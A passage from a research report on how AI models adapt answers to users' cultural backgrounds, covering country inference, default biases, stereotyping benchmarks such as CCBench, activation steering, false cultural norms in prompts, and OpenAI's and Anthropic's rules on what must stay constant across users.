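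### Averaging over the possible countries

An assistant doesn't have to settle on one country before it answers. It can consider every country the user might come from and weight each by its probability:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_B P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is a possible background and $y$ is a possible answer. The formula averages the probabilities of the answers, not the answers themselves. If the right oven setting is 200 degrees for one background and 400 for another, averaging the answers would give 300, which is wrong for both.

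Suppose someone asks in English how hot to set the oven for roast potatoes, and one cue leaves a 60 per cent chance that she is in the US, 25 per cent the UK and 15 per cent Australia. Suppose also that 95 per cent of users in the US want Fahrenheit, as do 5 per cent of users in the other two countries. The probability that she wants Fahrenheit is

$$0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.59.$$

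If the cues had instead left the assistant unsure whether the user was in France, Brazil or Japan, it could still have answered in Celsius with confidence, since all three use it. Uncertainty about the country matters only when the possible countries need different answers.

An assistant can use the rule from the section on guessing and asking to turn this probability into a decision. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 100 points and asking a question subtracts 20. Each extra word subtracts 0.7 points on a screen and 5 on a smart speaker. Adding "or 200 Celsius" takes three words.

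| Request | Guess | Ask | Give every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature on a screen, 60% chance of the US | 59 | 80 | **97.9** |
| Oven temperature on a speaker, 98% chance of the US | **93.2** | 80 | 85 |
| Tax deadline on a screen, five possible countries | 40 | **80** | 58 |

On a screen, the assistant should give both temperatures, because the second adds only three words. On the speaker, it should give Fahrenheit alone, because the cues are stronger and extra words burden the user more. In the tax example, if we assume that the most likely country has a probability of 40 per cent and that each of the other four deadlines takes 15 words, the assistant should ask where the user pays tax. Converting the 15 quantities in a long recipe adds about 45 words, a penalty of 31.5 points on a screen. The assistant should therefore use one system throughout if it is more than 80 per cent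 sure which one the user wants, and otherwise ask.

### No default is neutral

Many requests contain no cue, and the assistant then relies on a default, whether or not anyone chose it. When Miao and colleagues gave models only the final question and asked for the user's country, the models most often answered that it was unknown. Those that named a country mostly named the US. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 94 per cent of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not guess.

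Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which the US doesn't use in everyday life. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars. Metric units with US dollars suit none of the ten countries in the study.

The frequency of words in training data may explain part of this pattern. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" 113 million times, about twice as often as all the other currencies they tested combined. But the models preferred kilometres per hour even though imperial units made up about 70 per cent of the mentions of speed.

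A default suits some users better than others, and it fails the same people every time. Metric units, for example, suit most of the world but not Americans. Choosing the country with the most speakers of a language would minimise errors, but a user in Honduras would get an answer meant for Mexico whenever the two differ. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models already show a similar bias. Answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than their share of the Spanish data, and those for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. In English, models under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

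The problem remains when a model lists several answers, because it still has to choose which ones to include. One model, asked in Korean for the user's international phone code, offered the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open-weight models before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned versions listed more answers for each question. The longer lists covered countries that share a language more evenly, but they also included the US answer more often.

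An assistant that refuses to guess a user's cultural setting makes everyone answer a question, including the majority a default would have suited, so refusing isn't neutral either. A designer can at least choose the default openly. For example, a hospital in Auckland can set its assistant's default to New Zealand, state this beside any answer that depends on it, and let users change it.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

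Research on culture and language technology often treats a user's country as their culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers on the subject and found that 36 per cent used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures. In about 37 per cent of the 57 papers, the researchers described their chosen stand-in for culture as too limited or too coarse.

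In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that national borders result from politics, colonisation and migration and don't enclose a single way of life. They criticise one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

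People's accounts of their culture support the criticism. Van Liemt and colleagues' survey asked people to choose the three identities most important to their culture from a list of 19. Thirty-six per cent chose nationality, fewer than chose religion or tradition (48 per cent) or family (39 per cent). In Nigeria, 70 per cent chose ethnicity or tribe and 27 per cent chose nationality.

The deeper objection is that culture isn't a label, so a more precise label wouldn't fix the problem. It draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a person closing one eye. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick description gives enough context to show whether it was a twitch or a wink and what it meant to the people there. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) draws a similar contrast between gross domestic product, which reduces a country's economy to one number, and Bronisław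 Malinowski's study of the Kula Ring, a ceremonial exchange of shell ornaments between Pacific islands.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, apply the idea to language models. They want "thick outputs" that reflect formality, hierarchy and implied meaning, and that respond to the cues and intentions in the user's message rather than to a category the user belongs to. On this view, correctly identifying the user's country is only a small first step. They accept that no model can represent a whole culture, and suggest narrow targets such as Indonesian business culture.

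The proposal by Orlowski and colleagues is a preliminary sketch with no experiment to support it. It would also require users to give up considerable privacy, because a thick description of a user needs far more information about her than a country code does. They recommend using memory to collect contextual signals over time, which could recreate the problem with the communication aid that kept returning to its user's religion. They list informed consent among the principles to protect, but a user can't easily foresee what a long record of small cues will reveal.

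Researchers keep using countries as categories largely because they are practical. Surveys cover many countries, and it is easier to recruit people who have lived in Japan than people who share a particular way of life there. For some questions, the country is also the right category. Governments set tax deadlines, currencies and emergency numbers, and Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because countries standardise them. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that nationality remains useful as one layer among many, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating such proxies as "partial windows". Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman suggest that much of this work should aim to adapt a system to the people who will use it, which they call localization, rather than claim to understand a culture.

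Even units of measurement don't always follow national borders. Miao and colleagues left the UK out of their tests of distance and room size because British road signs use miles, while people often measure shorter lengths in metres. Some of the people who checked the conversations gave room sizes in *jō*, a traditional Japanese unit, or *pyeong*, a Korean one. The models never used these units, and the list of correct answers didn't include them. A user's country is probably an even less reliable guide to their values and customs.

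## Adapting the answer without stereotyping the user

Two sisters who grew up in the same house in Kathmandu may want different things from a doctor. One fasts on religious days and consults her parents before accepting any treatment, while the other doesn't fast and makes her own decisions. An assistant that correctly infers where they come from can still advise them badly, either by ignoring the background that matters to the first sister or by stereotyping the second with generalizations about Nepal.

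### People who follow some norms and not others

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, test whether models can tell such people apart. They took health-related norms from profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each norm rests on one or more values. The Nepali norm of deferring to family elders before accepting treatment, for example, rests on family duty and respect for hierarchy. A program randomly decides whether an invented person, or persona, holds each value, and then averages the results for each norm:

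$$\mu(N) = \frac{1}{|V_N|}\sum_{v \in V_N} A(v)$$

Here $V_N$ is the set of values behind norm $N$, and $A(v)$ is 1 if the persona holds value $v$ and −1 if not. If the values are family duty and respect for hierarchy, a persona who holds both gets an average of 1 and follows the norm. A persona who holds neither gets −1 and avoids it. If a persona holds only one, the average is 0 and the norm doesn't count towards the score. The program made ten personas for each culture, 60 in all.

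Each persona has 18 earlier conversations with an assistant, three of them about health. The personas never name their culture, but they may mention eating halal food or open with "Namaste". The model being tested then answers 52 questions from real health forums. GPT-5.2 checks each answer against a list of recommendations, one for every norm the persona follows or avoids, though it agrees only moderately with human judges. The table shows how often three of the five models accommodated each kind of norm:

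| Model and kind of norm | No history | With history | History, told to reason about culture | Norms stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, norms followed | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2, norms avoided | 47.3% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms followed | 2.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms avoided | 38.2% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, norms followed | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 23.7% |
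| DeepSeek-R1, norms avoided | 38.2% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 27.7% |

With the user's history, GPT-5.2 scored 51.7 per cent at respecting people who avoid a norm and 6.5 per cent at respecting people who follow one. The history added 4.4 points to the first score and 3.0 to the second. With no information about the user, the model already scored 47.3 per cent for norms avoided, since advice that never mentions fasting, for example, suits anyone who doesn't fast. Most of the 51.7 per cent therefore didn't require adapting to the user. Varadarajan and colleagues call this pattern a "Western default".

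Even when the prompt stated the users' norms, so the model didn't have to infer them, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22.2 per cent of the norms its users follow. Gemini and DeepSeek also became worse at handling the norms their users avoid. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but mentioning a custom in the prompt, even as something the user rejects, may make the model more likely to bring it up.

The scores for norms followed are low partly because of how the test was designed. The average Chinese persona follows 7.8 norms and avoids another 7.9, and the team chose questions that are relevant to more than 90 per cent of the norms. An answer about a rash could score well by covering family elders, herbal remedies, "hot" and "cold" foods and unlucky appointment dates, but few people would want to read it and many would find it insulting. A perfect score is therefore a poor target, but 6.5 per cent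 is still very low for people who had shown the assistant how they live.

### Naming the culture in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt an answer is to add a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" to the prompt. As the previous section noted, Veselovsky and colleagues found that this usually gains at least ten percentage points over relying on the user's language. They gave models nearly 12,000 questions with two options, one American and one local. One question asks which of two names, Sergey or Bill, is more likely to be the user's. The explicit–implicit localization gap is the difference between two scores:

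$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy with the country named} - \text{accuracy with only the language as a clue}$$

A gap means that a model has local knowledge but doesn't use it unprompted. The gap reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, at 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version.

Some of that reluctance is reasonable. When it wasn't given a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about which city the user lived in and 32 per cent of those about names. Guessing that someone who writes in Russian is called Sergey raises the score on this test, but it also stereotypes them a little.

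One drawback of naming the country was that longer texts became more alike in all five models tested. The team gave the models 24 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite, and sampled each one 30 times. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also found the texts more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

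Adding details about a user doesn't necessarily make the answer more personal. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with the real answers of 1,000 people. The models answered first with no information about the person and then with a profile listing details such as age, education, occupation and continent. For GPT-5.1, the profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's from 0.584 to 0.613.

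The team then checked how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. If the model varied as much as real people do, this would happen about half the time. With the profile, it happened 80.8 per cent of the time for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B, the most accurate of the seven models.

Zhong and colleagues call this "alignment by stereotyping", but a careful statistician would do much the same. Suppose the people in a group rate the importance of religion anywhere from 1 to 9, with most of them near 5. Guessing 5 for everyone gives the smallest average error, even though nearly everyone in the group is less typical than that guess. The pull towards the middle is therefore partly a result of guessing well from a group label alone. Good guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the profile made Qwen2.5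 7B less accurate and still pulled its predictions for 69.4 per cent of people towards their group. Whatever the cause, an assistant does harm when it treats the group's middle as the user's opinion.

### Reasoning about what the user has shown

A user's own words are a natural alternative to a label. In CCBench, telling GPT-5.2 to identify the cultural information in the history and decide how it should change the advice raised its norm-following score from 6.5 to 10.3 per cent, and roughly doubled Gemini's. Miao and colleagues got much larger gains from a similar instruction about units of measurement, perhaps because health advice requires many facts about a person, while one fact about a country is enough to choose Celsius.

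Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation in which the user asked for career or investment advice. GPT-5.1's pull towards the group fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, and the other six models also showed less pull. With 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also moved significantly away from the group. They conclude that assistants should remember what individuals have said and not store demographic labels.

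The accuracy figures make that conclusion less certain. When GPT-5.1 was given the conversations, its correlation with the real person was 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than the 0.584 it had with no information. The same happened with three other models. The conversations moved GPT-5.1 away from the group but didn't make it more accurate about the person. A conversation about pensions may reveal little about someone's views on religion or family, so a designer can't assume that a long history is informative.

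How an assistant stores a user's history also matters. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tested how well six open-source models picked up unstated norms over repeated encounters in a simulation of five cultures. Memory helped, and updating it after each session worked better than after every turn, but smaller models could infer a norm and still not act on it. Summaries can also increase stereotyping. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile along with some of the person's survey values as a "memory", its pull towards the group rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. A note that a user "has traditional values" may work as one more label. A specific record, such as her request for vegetarian recipes in March, is harder to use that way.

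### Steering the model's internal activations

Developers can also adapt answers without adding anything to the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes.

Veselovsky and colleagues made a vector for each culture by running the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", then subtracting one set of average activations from the other:

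$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{country named}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no country}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal activation, $h'$ is the steered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B in two languages. GPT-4o scored stereotyping and faithfulness to the culture from 0 to 1 by comparing pairs of texts:

| Measure | Language only | Steered | Country named |
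|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: local answers chosen | 55.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Russian: stereotyping | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Russian: faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| French: local answers chosen | 59.7% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| French: stereotyping | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| French: faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Steering recovered only part of the benefit of naming the country. When the questions had five options from different cultures, steering raised French accuracy from 23 to 31 per cent, while naming France raised it to 86 per cent. Steering did better on longer texts, which were more varied than those written with the country named. They were also less stereotypical in every language except French and more faithful in every language except Turkish. Many of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores, and no one from these cultures read the texts.

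Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, build vectors whose contents people can inspect. They call their summaries of each country Cultural Embeddings, and make and use them as follows:

1. The team collects about 200 statements about each of 22 countries, half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1, which had instructions to avoid clichés and country names.
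2. The model reads each statement. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler parts called features, records which features respond and how strongly. Many features match a recognisable idea. One responds to olives and olive oil, and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.
3. A program keeps the features that best predict which country a statement is about. A feature for breakfast is useless here because people everywhere eat breakfast.
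4. The program averages the remaining features over each country's statements. The result is that country's Cultural Embedding.
5. To steer towards a country, the program subtracts the average embedding of all the other countries, converts the difference back into activations, and adds it while the model writes.

The paper explains the method with an invented example of three countries and three useful features. The last row applies the fifth step to those numbers:

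| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Direction for Japan | +4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

Steering towards Japan makes the model write more about rice and less about baseball. It also makes the model write less about tea, although the Japanese statements mention green tea, because tea is even more strongly associated with the UK. The method amplifies what sets a country apart and suppresses what it shares with others. Much of anyone's life consists of things that people elsewhere do too, so steering too strongly is likely to produce a caricature.

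Khanuja and colleagues used the same creative prompts as Veselovsky and colleagues. When the prompts named no country, 33 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's responses most resembled the US embedding and 27 per cent the UK one. Two language models compared steered responses with responses to a prompt that began "I am from" followed by the country's name. They rated the steered response more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 per cent, with the rest tied. Steered responses also contained rarer cultural details in 53 per cent of comparisons, against 17 per cent for the prompt. Combining the two methods increased the win rate on faithfulness to 55 per cent.

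The comparison is biased towards steering, because the team chose the steering strength for each country by looking for the lowest one that outscored the prompt. Results also varied by country, with steering alone winning 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it lost 11.

The samples raise doubts about what the judges were rewarding. When the prompt for the kite story named Egypt, the model wrote about a boy called Youssef with a red and gold kite from his grandfather. With steering added, the boy was called Ka-Ra, lived beside the Nile and flew a kite decorated with hieroglyphs and the god Horus. The judges scored the second version higher for faithfulness, at 6 out of 10 compared with 5. It would suit a story set in the age of the pharaohs, but a child in Cairo today is much more likely to know someone called Youssef than someone called Ka-Ra. The features are slanted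 too. Those most distinctive of Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy concern food. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too hard could produce caricatures.

Other results are mixed. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B with vectors for different languages and found large gains for some combinations of language and region, losses for others, and no reliable improvement. *YaPO* (2026) trains its vectors instead of calculating them from averages, and reports closing the explicit–implicit gap in a test of fifteen cultural contexts. All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A user can also challenge a prompt that says "The user is Egyptian" more easily than a vector of several thousand numbers.

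### When the prompt is wrong about a culture

An assistant that relies on cultural information in its prompt also inherits the errors in it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested this with 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host. According to the team's source, a guide to national customs, Indonesians generally put a gift aside to open later. In some versions, the prompt states this norm. In others, it states the opposite, that people open gifts immediately. The table shows how often the models' advice matched the documented custom:

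| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

One false sentence lowered scores by 32 to 47 points compared with giving only the country's name, and every model scored lower than it did with no cultural information. The models still had the right knowledge, but they gave the stated norm priority whether or not it was true. When the team blocked Gemma from using the false sentence as it wrote, its score returned to 66.5 per cent, almost the same as without the sentence.

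The way the prompt presented the false norm greatly affected Qwen's advice. On a smaller sample, the advice matched the real custom 48 per cent of the time when the prompt simply stated the norm, 5 per cent when it attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, 86 per cent when it presented the norm as hearsay, and 91 per cent when the user expressed doubt about it. An assistant that looks up customs in travel guides is therefore especially vulnerable to false norms, because each claim comes with a source.

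Teaching the models more about each country made this problem worse. After fine-tuning on good advice for named countries, Gemma gave better answers when the prompt contained only the country, but it matched the real custom only 4 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a false norm. Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised that figure to 88 per cent, and it was just as high for eight countries left out of the training. The added examples also lowered Gemma's score with a true norm in the prompt from 93.5 to 88.5 per cent.

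A model trained to question false norms can also wrongly dismiss a user who describes a real custom of her own community, as Arif and colleagues point out. An Indonesian user might write, "In my family we open presents straight away." This contradicts the guide as a claim about Indonesia, but it is better evidence about her family than any guide. She is like a CCBench persona who avoids a norm, and an assistant that corrected her would be stereotyping her. The training data should include examples like hers, in which the right response is to believe the user.

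### Offering an adaptation openly

An assistant can adapt its answer without saying so when the user has told it about her own practices. If she has said that she eats halal food, it should leave bacon out of her meal plan without explaining Islam to her. If she has only written "Namaste", the assistant still doesn't know what she eats, whether she fasts or who helps her make decisions. Any adaptation based on the greeting is a guess from generalizations about a group, so the assistant should offer it as a suggestion she can ignore.

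A conditional sentence is a good way to adapt an answer without stereotyping the user. "If you're fasting, ask your pharmacist whether you can change the time of your dose" helps the sister who fasts, and the other can skip it in a few seconds. The assistant also doesn't have to decide which sister it is talking to or record a guess about her religion.

The scoring rule from earlier in the report shows when a conditional sentence is worth adding. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user fasts, a suitable answer is worth 100 points and each extra word subtracts 0.7. Silently assuming that she fasts scores 60. Adding a 15-word conditional sentence to ordinary advice scores 89.5, because the answer then suits both kinds of user and the extra words subtract only 10.5 points. But CCBench lists 20 norms for its Chinese personas, and a sentence for each would add 300 words and subtract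 210 points. The assistant should include only the conditions that would change what the user ought to do. Someone asking about taking tablets may need the sentence on fasting, but not one on unlucky dates.

Openness also makes errors easier to correct. The models in Arif and colleagues' study did much better when the user expressed doubt about a false norm, but users can do that only if the assistant states the norm it used. An assistant that writes "I've suggested waiting to open the gift, which a guide to Indonesian customs recommends" lets the host reply that nobody she knows does that.

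Adapting an answer without telling the user is hardest to justify when it removes information. If an assistant infers that a user has a conservative background and leaves contraception out of its advice, the answer may suit some users, but the others won't know that anything is missing. The assistant should instead keep the information and adapt how it introduces the subject.

### Where medical accuracy sets the limit

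Some of the norms in CCBench are dangerous, and an assistant shouldn't recommend them. The Chinese and Vietnamese lists include stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms subside, and the Burmese, Chinese and Nepali lists include putting off seeing a doctor until an illness is severe. An assistant can still use this information to explain to someone who tends to stop early why the full course matters, or to tell someone who tends to put off seeing a doctor which symptoms mean they shouldn't wait.

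Mentioning a patient's culture can also make a model's medical answers less accurate. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added details about patients' cultural identity and context to medical questions. Every model became less accurate when both were present, and a small model fine-tuned for medicine had one of the largest drops. For most models, the identity label alone reduced accuracy about as much as both together, while context alone reduced it less. This suggests working out the diagnosis without the label first, then adapting the explanation and practical advice.

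Some medical answers depend on where the patient is. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that clinical guidelines vary by region. It also describes workshops with citizens and health professionals in Latin America, which found that culture is closely tied to money, infrastructure and distance. A patient who lives five hours from a hospital needs a different plan from one who lives next door, regardless of their beliefs. The assistant can ask about these facts directly instead of inferring them from nationality.

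CCBench measures whether an answer accommodates a norm but does not separately check whether the advice is safe. In one example from the judge's instructions, an answer fails because it tells a patient to take medicine at the usual times during Ramadan, when the recommendation was to delay the dose until after sunset. For a medicine that has to be taken every eight hours, the failing answer is safer. A good assistant would tell the patient not to change the timing on her own, explain why the gaps between doses matter, and suggest asking her doctor before Ramadan whether another medicine would let her fast.

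## Deciding what must stay the same for every user

Of the two sisters from Kathmandu, only the one who fasts needs advice on when to take her tablets, but neither of them can safely take twice the maximum dose. An assistant that adapts to its users therefore needs some content that it leaves alone, and its designer should decide in advance what that is. A simple way to sort the content uses three levels:

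| Content | When it may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units, tone, examples | Whenever the context suggests it | Celsius for a cook in Lyon |
| Perspective | Only when the user asks | The case against car-free streets, as a shopkeeper would put it |
| Facts and safety information | Never because of who the user is | The warning that too much paracetamol damages the liver |

Perspective needs its own level because the same text can be useful or misleading depending on whether the user asked for it. A shopkeeper who asks for the case against car-free streets knows she is reading one side. If the assistant infers that she owns a shop and argues that side unasked, she may mistake it for a neutral answer.

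Keeping the facts the same doesn't mean giving everyone the same sentence, since many facts depend on circumstances. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the circumstances that make an answer true or false, such as the country, the date or a patient's kidney disease. Let $u$ and $u'$ be everything else about two users, such as their politics or how politely they write. The factual content of the answer, $F$, may depend on $x$ and $c$ but on nothing else:

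$$F(x, c, u) = F(x, c, u')$$

If a claimant writes in Polish, the assistant should reply in Polish, but the deadline it gives for appealing a benefits decision should be the same as in any other language. The deadline depends on the benefit and the country.

Deciding whether a detail belongs in $c$ or $u$ is the hard part, and the answer can change with the question. A patient's ancestry belongs in $c$ when she asks about screening for inherited diseases, because it affects her risk of some of them, but in $u$ when she asks how to appeal against a parking fine.

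### Borders, names and local law

Britain administers the Falkland Islands and Argentina claims them. A user in Buenos Aires will expect the assistant to call them the Malvinas, and a user in Leeds will expect "Falklands". The assistant can switch names without asking, because both refer to the same islands. If either user wants the argument for her country's claim, the assistant can write it.

The short question "Who do the islands belong to?" is risky because an assistant could please both users by giving each the answer her government would give. It should instead tell both users who governs the islands and who claims them. This is harder on a map, where a border leaves no room for a sentence of explanation, but a dotted line and a short caption can convey the same information.

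Some questions are about local law. Whether a user may legally buy cannabis depends on where she is, so her location belongs in $c$ and the answer should change with it. In other cases, the law restricts the answer itself. India, for example, makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that departs from the official survey, which shows the whole of Kashmir as Indian. An assistant there may be unable to draw the dotted line, but it can tell the user that Indian law determined the map.

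### When Gemini varied the wrong thing

In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Users had asked for historical subjects such as the American Founding Fathers or German soldiers of 1943, and Gemini had drawn them as people of various races. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

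The tuning made sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open. Always drawing a white person would be a poor default there. But the Founding Fathers were particular men whose portraits survive, so a request for a picture of them leaves no room to vary their race. Because the same property can be open in one request and fixed in another, a designer can't decide once for a whole product that "appearance" may vary.

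### OpenAI's written rules

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) similarly gives every instruction a level of authority. Context alone can override guidelines, which are the lowest level. Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override user-level defaults. Nobody outside OpenAI can override system-level rules, and no message can override root-level ones.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes tone and style as guidelines, so a model can infer them from the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which the company says shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, so that she knows about the change.

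This is looser than the table above, since it lets a user change even the facts by asking. The exception makes sense for a novelist who wants a chapter narrated by someone who believes the Earth is flat, because the novelist both gives the instruction and reads the result. But developers can also give explicit instructions, which outrank the user's and which the user may never see.

In one example from the 2025 Spec, the model gives everyone the same answer by keeping it vague. When asked whether the tooth fairy is real, it should say that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. An adult who wants a plain answer has to ask again. That is a minor inconvenience when the question is about the tooth fairy, but answering questions about vaccines the same way would create false balance.

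In February 2026, OpenAI applied its rules to whole countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026). It was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots elsewhere. In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localization may affect language or tone, but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires the company to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It also promises to identify anything it adds.

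The Estonian pilot fits these limits easily. A curriculum determines which topics students cover and in what order, so an Estonian history course may spend weeks on the Soviet annexation of 1940 while a Portuguese one spends an hour. The assistant can follow either course, but a Portuguese student who asks about the annexation should get the same dates and events as an Estonian one.

The limits are weaker where the law is restrictive. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, customization, personalization and localization should never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that wants a different answer can therefore pass a law that requires it. Telling users that something is missing, as the notice does, is much better than omitting it silently, but this works only for omissions. The debate answers in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's work leaned to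 one side through the space and order they gave to arguments, which a response can do without leaving anything out.

Some rules vary by age as well as by country. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). These build on the safety rules that apply to everyone, so teenagers get extra protection. Designers can use the same pattern elsewhere by setting a minimum for all users and letting local versions add to it.

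In the newest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document under five values. They ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm to a minimum, to be honest and open, to respect people's agency, and to show care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The new version also adds a default of following relevant social norms.

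These changes give context more influence over answers, so it is more important to be clear about what context may not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disputed borders and restrictive laws are difficult cases, and a designer who borrows OpenAI's levels will have to work through them separately.

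### What the rules ask of a model when a request is unclear

When a user's intent is unclear, the 2025 Spec tells the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and to state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. When the model is acting on the user's behalf, it should lean towards caution and minimise the permanent harm a misunderstanding could do. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to show her the list first, and to archive the emails so she can recover them.

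In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks her to correct any that are wrong. She can then confirm the whole trip at once. OpenAI warns that asking for approval of every trivial step could train people to approve everything automatically. Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in the smart-lock study, where people who had answered questions accepted more of the flawed recommendations.

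The Spec also tells the model to assume users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", so it doesn't ask trivial questions. This is a good rule for desktops and flights, but a worse one for family, food or religion, where a model's idea of the average person may come mostly from American text.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules. It asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request by considering what the person wants now, the deeper goal behind it, and the unstated standards that a good answer should meet. Claude should interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content would be too liberal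 if the person asked for help with its flow, since they probably don't want new arguments. Claude should ask what the person means when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The constitution also protects users from the businesses that build products on Claude. A business can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. These protections belong on the third level of the table because they apply whatever the business has asked for.

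The two companies would probably handle most unclear requests alike. OpenAI is more specific about actions that can't be undone, while Anthropic gives more guidance on how much to infer beyond what the user wrote. Both leave the model to judge when a question is worth the user's time, whereas the scoring rule of Berant and colleagues sets an explicit penalty for asking. Neither company's document guarantees how its models will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and the models that Su and Cardie tested hardly ever asked for clarification.

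### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its approach to localization, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a much more contentious plan with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi: a version of ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's dialect, political outlook and limits on speech (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

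That account of the political aim comes from one unnamed person, who was describing the UAE's hopes rather than an agreed specification. The two sides were still working out the details. OpenAI officials told Semafor that they were designing the version for the country's government. The company would further train an existing model rather than build a new one.

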